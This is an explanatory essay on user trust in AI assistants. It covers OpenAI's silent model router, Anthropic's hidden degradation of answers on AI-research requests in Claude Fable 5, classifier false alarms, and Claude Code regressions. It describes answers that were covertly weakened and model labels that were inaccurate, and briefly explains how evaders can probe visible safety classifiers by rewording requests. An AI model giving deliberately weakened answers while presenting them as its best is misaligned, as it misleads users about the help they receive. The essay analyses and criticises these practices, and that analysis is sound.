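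Choosing a model is also weak evidence of what someone would want in a crisis. A student who picks GPT-4o for its lively essays has not considered which model should answer if they become suicidal. Someone in that state may not think to change the setting, and attachment to the model could make them less willing to. In one of the posts in Lai's study, a user wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression, and called it "my everything". That person may have benefited from GPT-4o, but a bad answer from it could also do them serious harm.

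However, adults had chosen a model and, in many cases, paid for access to it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying users' anger at being switched from their preferred model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. Many were writing fiction, talking about a bereavement or describing a bad day, and were not in danger. A sudden change of tone could feel like a judgement on their state of mind.

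Even an accurate router would switch many people who are not in crisis. Suppose one in 300 ChatGPT conversations shows severe vulnerability, the rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, and a router catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Out of 30,000 conversations, it would correctly switch 90 and wrongly switch 598, so about seven in eight switches would be wrong. This could still be worthwhile if wrong switches only make replies slightly duller, since missing a crisis could lead to a death. It would be much harder to defend if the second model answered ordinary emotional messages badly. OpenAI did not give an error rate in its announcements.

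A router that evaluates messages one at a time can also miss danger that builds gradually. OpenAI later described changes that let ChatGPT use earlier context, including from other conversations, and reported safer replies in internal tests where the risk became clear over time.

The safety case for switching models is therefore strong for acute distress and weaker for emotional topics in general. It does little to justify switching silently. A notice might make a distressed person feel rejected, but it could briefly say that another model had answered without calling the user unstable.

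### A remedy for each complaint

| Complaint | What would help | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI took away the model I chose | Early notice, a transition period and, where safe, continued access | A label naming the new model |
| Nobody told me that another model had answered | An accurate label on the reply, with the reason for the switch | Bringing GPT-4o back |
| The answer is worse | Better replies, tested on the conversations that the router switches | A longer notice period |

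The first complaint is mostly about freedom, and a better model may not settle it. One user in Lai's study wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Continued access would meet this complaint most directly, but running old models costs money, and a company may have good reason to withdraw one it considers unsafe. Publishing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running GPT-4o, but anyone could then use it without the safety router. A transition period is a reasonable compromise for people who need to adapt their work, but it only postpones the loss for someone who sees the model as a friend.

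The second complaint is about good faith. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers in August, but the router then made the menu misleading. Someone who agreed with every switch could still object to a menu that showed the wrong model. The remedy is to disclose each switch when it happens, as Anthropic later did with the visible fallback described in the next section.

The third complaint is about the model's ability, and it can arise even when users get the model they chose and it is labelled correctly. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned on its Extended setting, and did not restore it until 4 February. The useful test of the safety router is whether the model it switches to gives better replies to people in distress without giving worse ones to novelists and the recently bereaved. If those users do get worse replies, OpenAI could narrow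 what triggers a switch or let users ask their chosen model to try again when there is no sign of danger.

### What users can see and control now

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described a menu that lets paying users choose a model and how long it thinks, within the limits of their plan. People who explicitly select GPT-5.6 Sol stay on it when newer models arrive. Users on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna and cannot choose Sol. If someone reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT may switch to another model. The guide does not mention the safety router, so users can't learn from it whether a message about suicide would still go to a different model from the one they selected.

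Users also need to trust the label that tells them which model answered. In August 2026, people complained in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that a weaker model, 5.5 mini, was answering while the label said "5.6 Sol used". A reply in the thread said a team was looking into it. The users seem to have inferred the switch from the quality of the answers, which is weak evidence because a good model can also give a poor answer, but they had no independent way to check.

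OpenAI now gives more warning before it removes a model. Users had about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement, but in May 2026 the company gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to some older models for those organisations while they adapt.

Users have continued to protest even when OpenAI gives notice before removing a model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 24 November 2026) reported that users were calling the model's planned removal "painful" and its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. More time to prepare may help them move their work, but only GPT-6.2's answers can change their minds about it.

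## The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. It also published a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. There it disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help with some AI research, without telling the user. Researchers and developers protested, and by the next evening Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. This addressed the objections of critics concerned mainly with the secrecy, but not of those who opposed any restriction on AI research.

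### From launch to apology

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but has extra safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic described three of these safeguards, which used classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for misuse. One covered cybersecurity, another covered biology and chemistry, and the third covered distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

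Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page card. It covered "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Ready (2026), who runs a small travel app, drew attention to the passage on launch day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The next day Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog under the same title, including Anthropic's statement that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

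Anthropic reversed course late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the passage and noted the change in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

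### What happened to a flagged request

Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector adjusts the model's activations, as in the experiment by Lasnier and colleagues. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to change how the model behaves. Anthropic did not say which of these it used for which requests.

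Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 how to divide the training of a large language model among thousands of chips, and Anthropic's system flags the request.

| Version of the safeguard | Who answers | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fable 5, with its effectiveness reduced | An ordinary reply |
| Revised, in Claude's apps | Opus 4.8 | A reply and a notice naming the model |
| Revised, through the API | Nobody, unless the developer has set up a fallback | A refusal with a category of reason |

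Some news reports confused the two versions. Anthropic's original wording ruled out a switch to another model, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 had originally defaulted to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* made the same mistake. It also said that Anthropic had not documented the restriction, though people had learned of the limits from the documentation.

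OpenAI's router silently passed some messages to another model, which still answered as well as it could, whereas Fable 5's hidden safeguard was designed to make a strong model's answers worse. Anthropic published no measure of how much worse, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the engineer would have been better off with Opus 4.8.

Anthropic (2026) confirms in Section 7.6 of the revised card that the original safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, in what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress that Anthropic tracked. Whether or not a language model can feel distress, the prototypes show that it is difficult to weaken a model on one subject without disrupting its reasoning in unplanned ways.

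### Why Anthropic wanted limits, and why it hid them

Anthropic said in the card that it worried Claude could speed up other developers building equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It noted that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but argued that technical limits would work better against people willing to break those terms.

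After the protests, the company emphasised national security more. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards kept Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimising an adversary's chips. This aim is narrower than slowing every developer with weak safeguards, and it would justify a narrower restriction. If foreign adversaries were the only concern, Anthropic could give vetted university researchers full access, much as it planned to do for some biologists.

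Anthropic hid the limits mostly for practical reasons. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible safeguards can be narrower, and Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly with few false alarms.

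In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains the reasoning for hiding the limits. If a notice appears whenever the classifier catches someone, an evader can reword the request until the notice disappears, and so learn where the boundary is. To stop this, the developer has to widen the boundary, which catches more innocent people. Without a notice, the developer can keep the boundary narrow.

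Secrecy has a real advantage here, and the developer Addy Osmani dismisses it too quickly when he argues that transparency and safety are not in tension. He is probably right that more clarity would remove users' "trust anxiety". But the advantage is limited, since a determined team could detect weakened answers by asking the same question in several ways, or putting it to another company's model, and comparing the results. Users with no reason to suspect a weakened answer would be the least able to detect it.

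### Objections to the restriction

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In his view, progress would continue, but one company would gain power over the rest. He proposed instead that the leading laboratory agree not to use its top model for frontier research while letting others use it.

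Anthropic would presumably reply that it has better safeguards than its rivals. That could be true, but the company has an obvious commercial interest in believing it, and much of the evidence available to outsiders comes from Anthropic itself. Howard's proposal would not stop the frontier from advancing, because if everyone else can use the model for frontier research, the second-placed laboratory can soon take the lead.

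Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said its safeguards would not affect most AI research, but it was unclear which work they would affect. Ready, who had trained a model to rank search results for the travel app, pointed out that ordinary companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. Critics quoted by Understanding AI also worried that the limits would stop academics from testing the model or doing research in the public interest.

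Mowshowitz defends the restriction because he thinks a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals use its product to build competing ones, whether for safety, profit or both. He also suggests that Anthropic probably trained Fable 5 on internal documents, in which case the model could reveal trade secrets, though Anthropic has not given this as a reason. He seems right that a company may restrict its product for commercial reasons, but it should say so when it does. Mowshowitz himself criticises Anthropic for presenting the limits purely as a safety measure.

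### Objections to the secrecy

Several of the angriest critics were willing to accept visible limits. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. He asked why it had not used the same kind for AI research. In his view, a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned".

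Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the hidden degradation "shockingly hostile". He also thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. According to Mowshowitz, though, Ball regarded Fable 5's other safeguards as crude but basically necessary.

As Ready explained, when Claude gives bad advice about a model that a company is training, the developer needs to know why. Claude may have been confused, the problem may have no solution, or a hidden policy may have taken effect. Depending on the cause, the developer might rephrase the question, abandon the approach or use another assistant, but with hidden limits they can't tell which to do. They may also spend days debugging code that Anthropic's safeguard has made worse, while paying to use Claude.

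Keeping the limits secret also conflicts with Anthropic's standard for Claude, which forbids the assistant to present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. That standard governs how the model behaves, and here the company was altering the model from outside, but the distinction would be little comfort to a user who received the weakened answer.

Mowshowitz partly defends the limits by pointing out that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects, and that users can't see most of the effects. But such training applies to everyone who uses the model, so public tests can reveal it. The hidden limits depended on a judgement about each request, so someone could read excellent test results for Fable 5, pay for it on that basis and receive something worse.

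### Why a small share did not reassure people

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits were therefore very unlikely to explain a bad answer for most people, though they could be the most likely explanation for an AI researcher.

Let *f* be the share of a person's requests that the safeguard flags. Assume that 5% of ordinary answers fail anyway and that every flagged answer is weak. The share of bad answers caused by the hidden limits is then:

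share = *f* / (*f* + 0.05 × (1 − *f*))

The table compares all users with a researcher who has 30% of requests flagged. The 5% and the 30% are both assumptions, not measurements.

| | All users | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged requests, all with weak answers | 30 | 300 |
| Ordinary answers that fail | 4,999 | 35 |
| Total bad answers | 5,029 | 335 |
| Share caused by hidden limits | 0.6% | 90% |

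Anthropic's estimate makes it conceivable that 30% of requests from organisations that build AI models are flagged. That would be the rate if all the flagged traffic, 0.03% of the total, came from 0.1% of organisations and each sent an average amount. These organisations probably use Claude much more than average, which would lower the figure. At ten times the average, 3% of their requests would be flagged, and hidden limits would still explain 38% of their bad answers.

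People whom the safeguard never affected also had reason to worry, because they couldn't know they were unaffected. Suppose a developer like Ready thinks there is a one in five chance that Anthropic counts their work as frontier development, in which case it flags 30% of their requests. When they get a bad answer, they should put the chance that a hidden limit caused it at 56%. If their work is exempt, that suspicion is wrong every time, but they can't tell that from the answers.

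The calculation exaggerates the problem if many flagged answers were still good enough to use. If only half of them were noticeably weak, hidden limits would explain 81% of the researcher's bad answers instead of 90%. Uncertainty about the 0.03% figure matters more. Mowshowitz noticed many people online confidently claiming that the real rate had to be much higher, though they could neither measure it nor check Anthropic's figure.

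He concludes that a visible safeguard that flagged ten times as many requests would have been less disruptive. This is persuasive, at least for honest users, because if a notice reliably appears whenever the safeguard is triggered, someone who gets a bad answer and no notice can rule out the safeguard and go back to looking for an ordinary mistake.

### Does page 13 count as openness?

One can reasonably argue that Anthropic was open about the limits. It volunteered the information in plain language on the day of release, with examples of its methods and an estimate of how many requests they would affect. The passage was in the system card's introduction, under a heading about new safeguards. Readers found it within hours, and the company changed its policy within two days. System cards exist partly to make that kind of criticism possible, and a company that expects only punishment for candour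 may disclose less in the next one.

The case against Anthropic begins with the launch post, which far more people were likely to read. In it, Anthropic promised to discuss each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn, but covered only the three visible ones and its new rules on keeping data. It also said users would be told whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8. A customer who read the whole post would reasonably have concluded that users would be told when Fable 5's safeguards applied. Anthropic had discussed the hidden safeguard in interviews with its own models before launch, so it had not simply overlooked the subject.

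Even after a prominent announcement, the main problem would have remained: users wouldn't have known whether the policy had affected the answer in front of them. Similarly, a garage could state in its published terms that it does poor work on competitors' vans, but a competitor collecting a van still wouldn't know whether the brakes were sound. Anthropic was open with the public about having a policy but did not tell users when it had affected their answers, and good faith requires both.

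Anthropic handled the correction better. In the changelog, it acknowledges that an earlier version of the card described different safeguards, and it lists where it changed the text. The changelog does not include the original wording, so anyone who wants to know exactly what Anthropic had planned has to rely on people who quoted it, such as Willison and Lambert.

### False alarms after the change

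Making the safeguard visible had a drawback that Anthropic had predicted: users might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake, while the company refined the system. The other classifiers were already producing false positives. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on the Wednesday after launch and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, although the same question got a normal answer the next day.

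At launch, the three classifiers Anthropic announced triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and the rate was far higher for some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

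*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A published score for "Fable 5" may therefore combine answers from both models. When the fallback is visible, users can see which model answered a question, but buyers who compare overall scores also need to know how often the fallback occurred.

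Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 later in June, after the US government objected to the model. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) describes the model's return at the start of July with new guardrails, and developers' mixed reactions to it.

Anthropic has since made the biology safeguard much narrower. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had begun with a very broad classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Work that could be used for both good and harm, such as virology and toxicology, remained off limits.

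Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that its cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that this would block some harmless work. All users can, however, use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

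Anthropic offers the current model, Claude Fable 5.2, to developers and on its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. No comparable false-alarm figures for this model seem to be public. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have published a separate rate for the safeguard on AI development in any Fable model since it estimated 0.03% for the hidden version. Researchers can now see when that safeguard stops them, but they still can't tell how often it stops people whose work it wasn't meant to cover.

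## What distrust costs users

People who distrust an assistant check its answers, tell it less and sometimes stop asking. These precautions catch errors, but they also take time and can keep people from getting good help. Many keep using an assistant they distrust, so a company's usage figures don't show what these users lose through distrust.

### Work that usage figures miss

In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) studied people who keep using language models despite serious doubts about them. They interviewed 36 graduate students at one American university for an hour each between May and September 2025. Twenty-one spoke English as a first language. All but one of the students used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, and 35 had encountered hallucinations.

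The researchers call the effort of managing such a tool "invisible labor", because chat logs record a student's prompts but not the hour spent checking the replies. They describe a cycle that starts again with each failure. The failure makes the student aware of a risk, and the student acts to reduce it and then finds a reason to accept whatever risk remains.

| What students did | Students (of 36) | Example |
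|---|---|---|
| Set limits on their own use | 35 | Doing most of the thinking themselves and asking for help when stuck |
| Split up their tasks | 33 | Handing over the code for routine plots and keeping the research ideas |
| Reworded requests | 32 | Repeating that a recipe must use only what was in the kitchen |
| Checked answers elsewhere | 31 | Taking each answer to another source before using it |
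| Gave up on particular tasks | 22 | No longer asking for research papers after getting fake ones |
| Told only some people | 15 | Mentioning it to friends in a bar but not to the lab |
| Compared several models | 12 | Putting one question to all of them |

Some of the extra work that distrust creates protects users' own skills, and would still make sense if the assistant were never wrong. One doctoral student had ChatGPT write all their statistical code and found that they had forgotten how to set up a basic table of data. They later spent two hours prompting it for a complicated operation without success, then learned to do it from documentation and videos in 30 minutes. Soon afterwards, they discovered that a function in its code was inventing the results they had hoped to see. The student now tries other sources first, which is slower for some tasks but maintains the knowledge they would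 need to spot another fake function.

Other students did not trust a chatbot but depended on it because it was the help available. One said "I cannot trust it", because it only produces words based on probabilities, but used it to prepare for a visit to the bank and to put ideas into English. Another had no writing tutor and so had nobody else to check their English.

Students with fewer alternatives may find it harder to stop using a chatbot. Sixteen of the 21 native English speakers had given up using one for at least one task, compared with six of the 15 other students. But a smaller share of the other students reported losing trust (eight of 15, against 17 of 21), so they may have had less reason to give up. The groups are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

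Viana and colleagues describe students' continued use of chatbots as compliance under coercion. Their interviews support this for some students, such as one who, exhausted and out of time, broke their own rule against using a chatbot for ideas. But the description is too strong in general, because people can resent a tool's faults and still choose it to save time. Twenty-nine students cited efficiency as a justification, 17 cited institutional demands, and one managed without chatbots altogether.

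The students volunteered for the study and described their own habits, and nobody timed their work. The interviews therefore show what kinds of work distrust creates, but not whether that work takes more time than the chatbot saves.

### When a check is worth making

A simple calculation shows when distrust pays. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a check takes two minutes and always finds the right answer, while an error that slips through costs ten minutes. Suppose also that the user would be right 60% of the time without the assistant. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the average cost per question in minutes is:

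- accepting the answer: 10 × (1 − *p*)
- checking it: 2
- doing without the assistant: 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4

Accepting and checking take the same amount of time on average when 10 × (1 − *p*) = 2, which gives *p* = 80%. The user should accept the answer if accuracy is above 80% and check it if accuracy is lower. The table adds a second set of questions, where an error wastes 100 minutes.

| Cost of an error | Assistant is right | Accept | Check | Do without | Cheapest |
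|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Accept |
| 10 | 80% | 2 | 2 | 4 | Accept or check |
| 10 | 70% | 3 | 2 | 4 | Check |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 2 | 40 | Accept |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 2 | 40 | Check |
| 100 | 70% | 30 | 2 | 40 | Check |

A user who misjudges an assistant's reliability loses the difference between the average time their choice takes and the average time the fastest choice would take. When an error wastes ten minutes and the assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who thinks it is right only 70% of the time will check every answer and waste 1.5 minutes per question. A user who stops using the assistant loses 3.5 minutes per question, or nearly six hours over 100 questions. The opposite mistake, trusting a 70% assistant as if it were right 95% of the time, wastes one minute per question. At these stakes, too much distrust can waste more time than too much trust.

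At higher stakes the balance reverses. When an error wastes 100 minutes, the break-even accuracy rises to 98%, so even an assistant that is right 95% of the time needs checking. A user who needlessly checks an assistant that is right 99% of the time wastes an average of one minute per question. A user who skips the check because they think the assistant is 99% accurate, when it is really 70% accurate, loses an average of 28 minutes per question. Distrust is then the safer mistake, because an unnecessary check wastes at most the two minutes it takes. One student in the interviews reported that a chatbot had recommended sterilising live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. Looking up the procedure takes minutes, so it is worth doing even if such advice is rare.

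The calculation assumes that users can catch every error by checking, which few can. If a check caught only half the errors, checking the 70% assistant at the lower stakes would take 3.5 minutes (two for the check and 1.5 for the errors it missed), and accepting its answers unchecked would take less time. Checking can also take more time than the help saves. The student who gave up asking for research papers thought that sorting the real ones from the fakes took at least as long as finding papers another way. If so, giving up was a sound judgement about that task, and the student could keep using the assistant for others.

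### Telling it less, switching and staying away

Some users withhold information to limit the harm an assistant could do. Ten of the 36 students had privacy concerns, and some of the limits they set were on personal data, as with the Snapchat users who withheld details from My AI. Withholding information can make answers worse in ways the user won't notice. Someone who asks whether a painkiller is safe but leaves out their kidney disease may get advice that is correct for a healthy person and dangerous for them. They could protect their privacy more safely by mentioning the disease but leaving out their name and employer.

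Checking an answer with a second assistant can expose an error when the two disagree. If they agree, the answer may still be wrong, because both models may have learned the same falsehood from similar text. A user who switches assistants permanently also has to learn where the new one tends to fail. If they switched because of hallucinations in general, the new assistant will probably have them too.

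People who never use chatbots avoid this work but also get none of the help. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 51% of US adults said they never used one. Of these non-users, 76% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason, 79% gave concern about their personal information, and 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

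Among non-users, 60% called having no interest in chatbots a major reason for not using them, and 45% said the same of accuracy, so distrust was not necessarily what kept them away. Someone with no use for a chatbot loses little by avoiding it, and the survey didn't measure what non-users were missing. But those who would benefit from a chatbot never see the answers that might correct their opinion.

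### Rejecting good advice

Psychologists were studying the rejection of good automated advice before chatbots were common. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them for accuracy. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily.

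By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people making numerical estimates, such as how popular a song would become, adjusted them more towards advice they thought came from an algorithm than advice they thought came from a person. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

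The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes, while people in the later experiments mostly hadn't seen how well the algorithm performed. This also fits the finding that people readily followed the always-wrong adviser until they saw the correct answers. Neither study shows that people have a fixed attitude to machines, and both concerned numerical predictions, which don't come with a fluent argument.

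People have rejected correct answers from language models as well. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw bare answers rejected a third or more of the right ones. Some suspicion was reasonable, since half of all the answers were wrong, but participants were poor at judging which ones to reject. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, they rejected almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

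### Medical advice that doesn't get through

An accurate assistant can also fail to help people who trust it if they leave out information it needs or can't tell which part of its reply matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

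The models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group.

The conversations show that much of the help was lost before trust could matter. People often gave the models incomplete information, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. In the others, people had no relevant diagnosis to accept or reject. The rest of the help was lost when a model mentioned a relevant condition but the person did not include it in their answer. Distrust may explain some of these cases, but the models often suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and people may not have known which to choose.

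In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI's predictions alongside chest X-rays, so the radiologists did not have to describe the case or ask the right question. The predictions still did not consistently improve their diagnoses. One reason was that the radiologists under-relied on the AI, giving its information too little weight compared with their own. They also made a mistake unrelated to distrust by failing to allow for the overlap between what they and the AI could each see in the image.

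Each problem needs its own remedy. Radiologists who underrate a system might benefit from seeing how often it has been right. That record would do little for a patient who doesn't think to mention when the headache began. An assistant that asked when it began would help the patient more.

### More users, and plenty of doubt

Surveys show that chatbot use is growing quickly while many people remain sceptical. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question's wording in between. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. It had reached 51% by 2026, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), which cites the latest survey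 in the series, co-written by Simon.

Simon reports that 75% of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the replies, as did 76% of those who asked for advice. But when people who use AI for information were asked why, 64% chose speed and ease, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. For many people, then, an answer only has to be good enough for the purpose, and they might not switch to a more accurate rival if it were slower.

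Some people also use chatbots for news while doubting their accuracy. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Among those who ever did so, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes, and they may have missed other errors.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to try them. Users also had doubts, and those who clicked through to an original source were more likely than people coming from search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news. However, the survey's figures imply that fewer than half of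 people who get news from chatbots click through always or often.

Many surveys measure opinions about AI's effect on society rather than about whether its answers are right. In February 2026, 40% of US adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to do good. Yet 30% said chatbots helped their own productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and also the most likely to expect harm to society (48%). By June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to the Pew Research Center. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

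Users can fear what AI will do to jobs and still accept its correction to a spreadsheet formula without contradicting themselves, because AI's effect on jobs and whether the formula works are separate questions.

The distinction matters when people refuse an assistant's help on principle. Among the graduate students, nine had concerns about the environment and 11 had ideological objections. A student who avoids chatbots because of the electricity they use may know that the answers are good. They give up useful help, but they haven't misjudged the assistant, and they would have no reason to change their mind if the model became more accurate.

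## Repairing trust after Claude Code got worse

Distrust is sometimes justified. When a product has failed, the company has to regain its users' trust. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, complained that it had become careless, and many suspected the company of quietly saving money. In April, Anthropic confirmed that the product had got worse and blamed three mistakes. An explanation like this can restore trust, but users benefit from that trust only if the product deserves it.

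### How the suspicion grew

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. On 2 April, a long analysis of one user's logs appeared on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. It concluded that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. VentureBeat (2026) attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD.

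Users had some reason to look for a financial motive. On 26 March, Anthropic had tightened usage limits at peak hours to manage demand, and it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported recent outages and widespread speculation, some of it from competitors, that the company was short of computing power. People began to talk of "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product.

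Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and had told users in a dialog box. Elsewhere he called claims of a secret downgrade false. His colleague Thariq Shihipar said that Anthropic did not degrade its models to cope with demand. But one developer on the forum had missed the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated having lost perhaps a day's work. A commenter who claimed to have written the log analysis accused Anthropic of hiding Claude's reasoning so that customers would not notice how much it had been reduced.

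### Three mistakes

Anthropic published its post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April.

| Change | Dates | Result | Effect Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude reasoned less | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude lost track of its own work | No figure |
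| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons. More reasoning usually improves the work, but it takes longer and uses up more of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. It later called this the wrong tradeoff and restored the higher default. VentureBeat notes that the 7 April changelog entry listed business customers and developers who pay for the API, so individual subscribers may have waited longer for the change.

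Suppose a developer asked Claude to change how a program handles dates, then went to lunch for more than an hour. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, where the model can use it to see why it made each edit. When the developer returned, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of the bug, it cleared all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn after that. Claude kept editing with less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because Claude Code could no longer reuse stored text. The faulty code had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test, and finding the cause took more than a week.

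The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. It discovered the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests.

As compensation, the company reset every subscriber's usage limits. It also promised to run broader tests on each change to Claude Code's instructions, to gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable, and to have more staff use the same version as the public. The post does not mention refunds.

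### What the users got right

Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although Willison (2025) had remarked that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The earlier remark came when Anthropic admitted to a fault that had lowered the quality of Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

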